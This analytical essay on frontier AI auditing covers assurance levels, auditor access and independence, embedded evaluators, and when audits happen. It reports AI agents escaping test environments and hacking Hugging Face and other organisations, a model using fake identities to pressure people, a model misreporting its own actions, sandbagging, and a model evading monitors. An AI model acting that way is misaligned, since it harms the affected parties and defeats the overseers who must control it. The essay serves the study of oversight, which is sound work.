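| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; chain of thought; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | That unsampled areas resemble sampled ones, and that the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more |
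| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; automated monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks built into hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

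A reader of a favourable AAL-1 report can conclude that competent outsiders looked at one system and found nothing glaring. They could have caught a dangerous capability that standard tests reveal, or an obvious conflict between the company's policies and its documents, but not deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues accept that this would not count as an audit in some other fields.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, look for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming in tests), and compare the rules for release with records of what happened. The reader may conclude that the company did what it said in the areas examined. Such an audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could still hide an entire training run.

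An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company, and someone other than the company must fund it. The auditor could report, for instance, that records of computing use rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That should satisfy a reader who suspects the company of cutting corners, but not one who has a great deal to lose and expects the company to cheat at every opportunity.

AAL-4 is for that last reader. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and they borrow from arms control. Inspectors would visit data centres at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

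The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These developers could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system less than three months behind the best. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and counted a few pilots, but most outside testers had only an ordinary user's access. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. The AAL-2 forecast now looks optimistic, since developers and evaluators were still negotiating basic terms in October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

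Charnock and colleagues use similar labels, AL1 to AL3, for a different scale, which describes the access an evaluator receives, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could still know almost nothing about the rest of the company.

### One claim at each level

A company can honestly but wrongly claim that the model it has released is the one the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to compressed or weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without telling the people running the tests.

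An AAL-1 auditor would normally accept the company's written statement. The auditor could also ask the tested and released versions the same questions, but a language model's answers vary between attempts. If the tested version chose a certain answer 70 per cent of the time and the released version 60 per cent, the auditor would need about 350 answers from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

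Brundage and colleagues assign this check to AAL-2, where auditors develop a statistical signature of the model. An auditor could, for example, record the probabilities the tested model gives to possible next words on a fixed set of prompts, then repeat the measurement on the deployed version. If the weights are identical, the figures should match except for small differences due to hardware. But a dishonest company could recognise the auditor's account and send the auditor's queries to the tested model while giving customers a different one. The auditor could make this harder by also testing through ordinary customer accounts, though those accounts may not show the probabilities.

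With AAL-3 access, an auditor could monitor which files the servers load and compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight files, which would change if anyone altered a single number. This would catch most attempts at substitution, provided nobody had tampered with the monitoring software. At AAL-4, the chips would supply signed evidence of what they were running, so the auditor would no longer have to trust the company's software.

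AAL-2 is thus the lowest level that can verify the claim if the company is honest but possibly careless. If the company might cheat, auditors need at least AAL-3. Even a perfect match between weight files verifies only the model, not the whole product. Opus 5.5, for instance, hands most cybersecurity tasks to an older model.

### The dispute over secrecy and security

Casper and colleagues propose an interface that would let auditors run white-box tests on the developer's own servers, without needing a copy of the model's weights. This responds to developers' worry that outside access could lead to the theft of those weights. OpenAI already offered a narrow version of such an interface when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. The interface needs careful design, because an outsider can infer a model's internal dimensions from its word probabilities, and certain combinations of internal values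 could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Auditors who work on company premises can test more flexibly, with less risk of a leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long worked this way and has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where the auditor can run tests without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves with software from OpenMined, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use.

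Trade secrets are harder to protect because auditors can remember them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators who work inside the company, and barring those evaluators from working at a rival at the same time. Watching evaluators would conflict with Brundage and colleagues' call for test environments that the company cannot observe, so that it does not learn the tests. Exclusivity would further limit the supply of evaluators, who are already scarce.

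Some of what auditors see could help an attacker, including transcripts about pathogens and methods for getting past the filters. Tiered clearance would limit each person to what their task requires. A biologist would read the pathogen transcripts, for example, and a security specialist would examine the access logs. Charnock and colleagues cite precedents from other industries for such controls, including temporary accounts and separated duties. Tiering makes leaks less damaging, but it also makes any one auditor less likely to notice how two weaknesses combine, so the lead auditor needs broad access.

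The auditor's fee is a minor expense for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations. Staff time is a greater burden, because the engineers who could set up secure access may already be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the two sides would not have to negotiate from scratch for each audit.

Redacted reports are the most contested remedy. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text, but redacts confidential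 information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and essential to judging the risk. The threshold at which a filter blocks a request, for instance, is proprietary, useful to attackers, and necessary for judging the filter. If a report notes only that it has major redactions, readers can't tell whether the missing text would change the conclusion. Someone who has read the full version can judge this, and Anthropic let METR read the full version of its sabotage report. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may.

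OpenAI has combined on-site work with redaction, though in an investigation after an incident rather than a pre-deployment audit. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues criticise the terms, under which the investigators had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

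The visit was planned for two days but lasted six. The investigators noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on their third and last visit. Reviewers working only from documents sent to them might never have obtained it. METR and Redwood praised the access OpenAI eventually gave and stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that, in drafting, editing and redacting the report, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

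## Who carries out the audit

METR and Redwood could enter OpenAI's offices only at OpenAI's invitation, so they had reason to worry about deterring developers. How freely examiners can work depends on who pays and appoints them, what they may publish, and whom they answer to. A frontier developer could face four kinds of examiner.

| Examiner | Who pays | Who appoints | What it may publish | To whom it answers |
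| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit | The developer | The developer's board | Normally nothing | The board |
| Private or non-profit assessor | Donors, the developer, or both | The developer | What the contract allows | Its own board and funders, and the developer under the contract |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, though a voluntary test also needs the developer's consent | What the government and its agreements with developers allow | A minister or department |
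| Regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through compulsory fees | The legislature, by statute | What the statute allows or requires | The legislature and the courts |

### Internal auditors

An internal audit function is a department that checks the rest of the company and reports to the board instead of the managers whose work it examines. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a chief audit executive who would assess an AI developer's risks and propose a plan of reviews for the board to approve. The reviews could cover the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and logging), and governance, including who may override a safety decision.

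Gomez and colleagues expect findings about the model to cost the most, because producing them takes scarce specialists, and to go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. Findings about governance cost less and last longer. The company could staff the audit department itself, hire an outside firm, or have an internal head bring in outside specialists. The last option makes it easier to give people different levels of access to sensitive material, and the outsiders add some credibility.

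Internal auditors don't have to negotiate access. At Anthropic, for example, an internal audit department could have looked for the gap in the biological-weapons filters without being invited to. The weak point is the board, because if it wants the launch as much as the managers do, it can ignore an unfavorable report without anyone outside the company knowing. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the work.

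### Private and non-profit assessors

Developers that want an outside opinion usually turn to a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). These groups include METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; and Transluce, a research lab that examines model behaviour.

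OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. Donations can reduce the dependence on fees. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

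The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its statement required assessors to get written approval before publishing. They also made the contract's terms confidential, so assessors bound by them could not freely tell readers how the contract limited their reports. OpenAI did approve reports by METR, Apollo and others, and said it reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy.

Assessors may also limit what they report. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment covering several companies, that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons of their capabilities or safety. It stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what assessors and the public should learn. Such comparisons would probably have helped a government decide which developer to inspect first.

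These groups nevertheless find things that the companies have missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood. Auditors who need a company's invitation can therefore do valuable work, but their access matters most when the company would rather not grant it.

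The Frontier Model Forum defends letting developers decide when to use outside assessors. It argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It says developers should bring in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and give them only the minimum information necessary. The Forum also points out that few organisations can do this work well, that they lack common technical standards, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

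The Forum is right that competent auditors are scarce, and a law requiring audits immediately would not create more of them. But its members are the companies being audited, and a developer with something to hide is the most likely to decide that an assessment is inappropriate. The Forum's account of what assessors need is therefore more useful than its view of who should decide whether an assessment takes place.

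### Government institutes and regulators

A government institute is financially independent of the developers it tests, and they cannot replace it with a cheaper competitor. In the United States, however, such testing depends on voluntary agreements, whereas a regulator has legal powers. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts the treatment of AI with that of cars, which the American road-safety regulator crashes into walls before publishing the data and setting standards.

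Law enforcers can also act without a company's invitation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can't replace an audit because it comes after the harm, but a company can't end it the way it can end an assessor's contract.

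### Should public bodies test the models?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio equipment and company accounts. For each industry, they estimated how uncertain and severe the risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. They then looked at how much of the auditing a public body does. Public bodies do a great deal of it in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms do most of it for radio equipment, because there are very many devices, the potential harm is relatively low, and a device can be checked without extensive trials.

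Stein and colleagues base a procedure for governments on this pattern. They first ask whether an audit is critical, meaning that the risks are serious or poorly understood, the claims are hard to verify, or the evidence is sensitive. If so, a public body should carry it out or appoint the auditor. They then ask who has the skills and staff, since a public body may be unable to keep up with many routine audits.

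One proposal for frontier AI divides audits between public bodies and a private market. Public bodies would take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Private auditors would handle governance audits, most security audits, and simpler tests such as benchmarks. Public bodies would supervise this market by accrediting auditors and setting quality standards, with consequences for firms that fall short.

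The comparison shows how governments have divided the work but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, not which divisions are effective. They assume that a regime works well if it suits the conditions of its industry. Aviation is an awkward example, because it ranks high for public involvement, yet the American regulator let Boeing certify nearly all the parts of the 737 MAX. The case for public testing of AI must therefore rest on its premises about secrecy, cost and expertise.

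Secrecy is a reason to reserve deep tests for public bodies, because these tests can reveal how to misuse a model and officials can hold security clearances. The argument is persuasive for weapons, where judging an answer may require classified knowledge. But it would be better to decide which tests to reserve by what the tester will see, since deeper access does not always produce more sensitive evidence. A biologist using ordinary prompts may get a dangerous transcript, while a researcher studying the model's internal activity may learn nothing that a terrorist could use.

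Private assessors can keep secrets too, but developers don't fully trust them to. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Civil servants would not work for a rival company at the same time, but they might later take a job with one. Small organisations also attract attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

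Stein and colleagues argue that quality matters more than speed in audits because thorough tests are expensive and unstandardised, and that there may be few enough developers for a public body to handle the work. They estimate that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Testing for four threats at five developers at the same time would then take up to 240 people, which is consistent with their overall estimate of hundreds of auditing staff for a country like the United States. They call that estimate rough, and it may now be too low because they scaled it to the American industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion.

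The premise holds if a government is willing to pay. Hundreds of salaries are a small expense for a state and for this industry, but whether a government will pay is a political question that can't be answered by comparing industries.

Testing a model takes specialists in machine learning and in the relevant danger, such as virology. Stein and colleagues think that public bodies can build these skills if the public cares enough about the risk. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, where technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of auditing teams. For now, developers and small assessors have much of the experience in testing frontier models, so Stein and colleagues suggest teams of officials, outside experts appointed by the government, and senior people from the developer.

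The other half of their proposal is a market for governance audits, which they assume are fairly standard and rarely involve dangerous information. Gomez and colleagues agree that established audit methods carry over well. But an auditor who asks whether managers ignored a warning must understand the warning and find staff who will talk about it. An auditor chosen by those managers is badly placed to do this. Governance auditors may therefore need to be publicly appointed as much as model testers do, even if private firms carry out the audits.

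### CAISSI as a test case

The American public testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If each specialist cost $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISSI's budget would pay for 50 people, with nothing left for computing, and the British budget would pay for about 400. METR's recent commitments come to seven times CAISSI's annual budget, though they may cover several years.

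CAISI also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress started asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

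Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions, so this claim is less certain than those about the budget and the vacancy. Critics fear the government could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think access to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre would be of little use outside the government if it could not publish unwelcome results.

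Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as highly independent partly because the public can scrutinise them, but CAISI's silence prevents much of that scrutiny. Although the centre doesn't need a developer's fees, it depends on an administration that wants American companies to dominate AI. The centre also lost staff in 2026 while public concern about AI rose sharply, which undercuts the premise about expertise.

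These failures of one institution under one government don't show that public testing must fail, but they do suggest that a law would need to provide a budget set for several years, a director whom the president cannot dismiss at will, and a duty to publish. A government could also appoint and pay private specialists to do the testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so CAISSI's whole budget would pay for between 16 and 33 of them.

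### Conflicts of interest and their remedies

Enron shows how a client can influence its auditor without bribing anyone. In February 2001, partners at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client and thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, according to documents that congressional investigators released in 2002. Andersen kept Enron as a client. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

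Andersen had competent people, and at least one of them saw part of the problem, but the client could influence which of them had a say. AI assessors face a milder version of this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms under which OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a company could interpret them too broadly to keep out an assessor it finds difficult.

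After Enron, Congress made lead audit partners rotate off a client after five years. Rotation keeps friendships and habits from building up. AI has so few qualified assessors that changing the whole organisation every few years could mean replacing a good assessor with a poor one. Rotating the people in charge would be more practical. A cooling-off period before an assessor may join the developer serves a similar purpose, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest among its protocols.

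Separate funding has better experimental support. Stein and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues on a two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others recheck some readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

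The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of how auditors were paid. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a frontier model. But the experiment suggests that a payment pool should come with a change in who appoints the auditor. If developers paid into a common fund but each chose its own auditor, auditors would still have a reason to please the developers that chose them.

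Accreditation addresses auditors' incompetence more than their lack of independence. A licensing body can check an auditor's skills and security and withdraw the licence after bad work, provided it has criteria to judge by. In the meantime, some assessors have started with disclosure. Transluce plans to document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote frontier AI audits and develop standards for them.

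Under liability rules, an auditor who carelessly approves a dangerous model must pay for the resulting damage. This encourages care, but a small non-profit could never cover the damage from a catastrophe, so it might refuse the work or qualify its findings until the report was useless. Liability would work better with a cap, compulsory insurance, and protection for auditors who followed agreed methods and were still wrong.

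### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working inside it. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Apollo Research, which was preparing to become such an evaluator and so had an interest in the outcome, argued for the idea in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

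Anthropic first named Accenture as its evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

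Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted text.

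Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Since the announcement, METR has published external reviews of the report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

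Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

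The terms announced a month later partly address this, since an evaluator that can publish without permission can embarrass a company. But they don't address the objection about authority, because Anthropic can still send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with the examiners regulators place inside it. Anthropic itself compares its evaluators to bank examiners and admits that the parallel is imperfect.

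In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to speak.

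On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

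Transluce said that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, including any results on those models.

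Critics said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

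Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, under which companies are asked only to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The terms still improve on those in the older contract excerpts, because Transluce and Apollo can at least tell the public how OpenAI has limited their work. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.

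## When the audit takes place and what it can stop

An auditor with good access can still arrive too late. The argument for auditing a model just before its external release has four premises:

- Serious harm follows mainly from release, which puts the model in strangers' hands.
- Testers can foresee much of that harm.
- A release is hard to reverse, above all if the developer publishes the weights.
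- Someone can delay or restrict the release if the findings are bad.

The argument depends on all of them. If a release were easy to undo, for instance, a developer could release first and correct mistakes later.

### Harm before release

The essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a company's own AI agents could cause harm before release. They could sabotage the company's research, copy their weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them, and some of this could happen during training. The essay compares AI developers with researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who must take strong precautions long before anyone deploys the results.

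The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests. They took limited private data from Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. An audit triggered by external release would not have examined that model.

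The trouble had also begun much earlier, with the agents' first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training. An agent reached the internet on 26 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, 60 days after the first message. An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the weeks when someone could most easily have stopped the agents.

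On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each breach happened in a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies, also during a cybersecurity test. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

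Outside testing carries the same risk. *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article posted by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, describes how a Meta model under development hacked another company's system after an independent testing firm misconfigured its environment. It also reports that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos created fake online identities to try to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. Auditors who test such models need strong containment of their own to prevent the audit itself from causing harm.

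None of these incidents came close to the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The premise still holds for misuse, because a terrorist would have to steal an internal model or get help from staff to use it. But it fails for models that exceed their authority, which may be more dangerous in internal use. The July tests had run without ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which OpenAI later found could reduce a model's propensity to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

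### Foresight, reversal and the power to stop

Testers tend to look for dangers they already know about. After July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of runs without the product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test after the accident it was meant to detect.

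A test that catches only some dangers can still be worth running. OpenAI's internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, the model it was planned to succeed. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI learned this before it had put the model into ChatGPT. How well such results predict behaviour after release is a separate difficulty.

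Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it released the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly withdraw it or tighten its filters, which weakens the case for auditing it beforehand. But withdrawal doesn't retrieve stolen data or erase instructions that someone has already saved. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model to allow more safety tests and wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as reported in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. It was the model's second postponement that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*.

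The most thorough audit should therefore come before a developer publishes a model's weights. A hosted model released first to a small group of customers needs a less thorough audit at the start, provided someone examines it again before the developer widens access.

A company can always stop the release of its own model but may be reluctant to do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Where the law doesn't require a company to hold a model back, an auditor can only try to make the company more willing, by giving its board, customers and insurers evidence they would not otherwise have.

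If a company holds back a model, a competitor may still release a similar one. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those of the models in the July incident. In that case, a delay won't prevent the danger, but it does give people time to prepare. During its tests, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the people who maintain the software. Maintainers can use the delay to repair such flaws before attackers have a similar model.

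### What a single audit covers

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to March and gives it to its own engineers on 1 April. An outside auditor examines it from 1 to 14 June. The developer releases the model on 1 July and updates it on 1 September.

| Date | Stage | Does the June audit cover it? | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | Training | Only in hindsight, through records | The model escapes its test environment before the auditor arrives |
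| 1 April | Internal use begins | Only in hindsight, through logs and interviews | Engineers give the model access to sensitive systems |
| 1 to 14 June | External test | Yes, for the version and safeguards tested | The auditor misses a danger, or the test itself causes harm |
| 1 July | Release | Yes, if nothing relevant has changed since 14 June | Someone loosens a filter or swaps the version |
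| 1 September | Update | No, unless the auditor examines the change | The update adds a capability or weakens a safeguard |

By the time the auditor finishes, the developer's engineers have used the model for over ten weeks. The auditor may find in the logs that the model misbehaved in April and can recommend better controls for the next model, but it is too late to prevent the misbehavior. The developer then has 17 days before release to make changes that the auditor never sees. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

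### Earlier, repeated and continuous checks

One remedy is to examine the model before the company's own staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. Staff can't use such a model until it passes. This covers the ten weeks in the invented timeline, but OpenAI runs the evaluation itself and decides what counts as a pass.

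Amodei's proposal of 30 November would go further, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step as well as the commercial release. Before training, there is no model to test. An auditor could examine the security of the computers, the monitoring plan, and forecasts based on earlier models, but would have to return during training to check the forecasts.

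Between auditors' visits, only automated monitoring can keep up with a model's activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) or in evaluations. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored.

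OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it improved the monitor's ability to catch that kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, which weakens this evidence. Astra may also be harder to monitor than earlier models. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

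Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the agents escaped. An auditor could have found this gap without reading any transcripts, by comparing a list of everything the models were running on with a list of what the monitors covered. Outsiders don't need to watch the alerts themselves, and can add the most to continuous monitoring by checking its coverage and trying to evade it, as METR did at Anthropic.

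Auditors could also repeat the audit whenever something important changes, but it is difficult to decide what counts as important. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos 48 days later, on 9 November, so an auditor who needed two months per model would still have been working on the first when the others came out. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that rate holds, a six-month-old audit would be about as far behind the company's newest model as a year-old one used to be.

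Brundage and colleagues would time audits by how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would study governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, since these change slowly, and would return after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would track things that change quickly, such as API behaviour. This is a better plan than a full audit of every update, provided the auditor lists in advance which changes would make the last finding out of date, so that the developer doesn't decide this for itself. For a hosted model, the list could include a new training run, access to new tools, and the removal of a filter.

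The audit at release should stay, because it is the last check before the public can misuse the model. But a developer's most capable models also need an outside check before internal use, whether or not the company plans to sell them.

### What can follow from a bad finding

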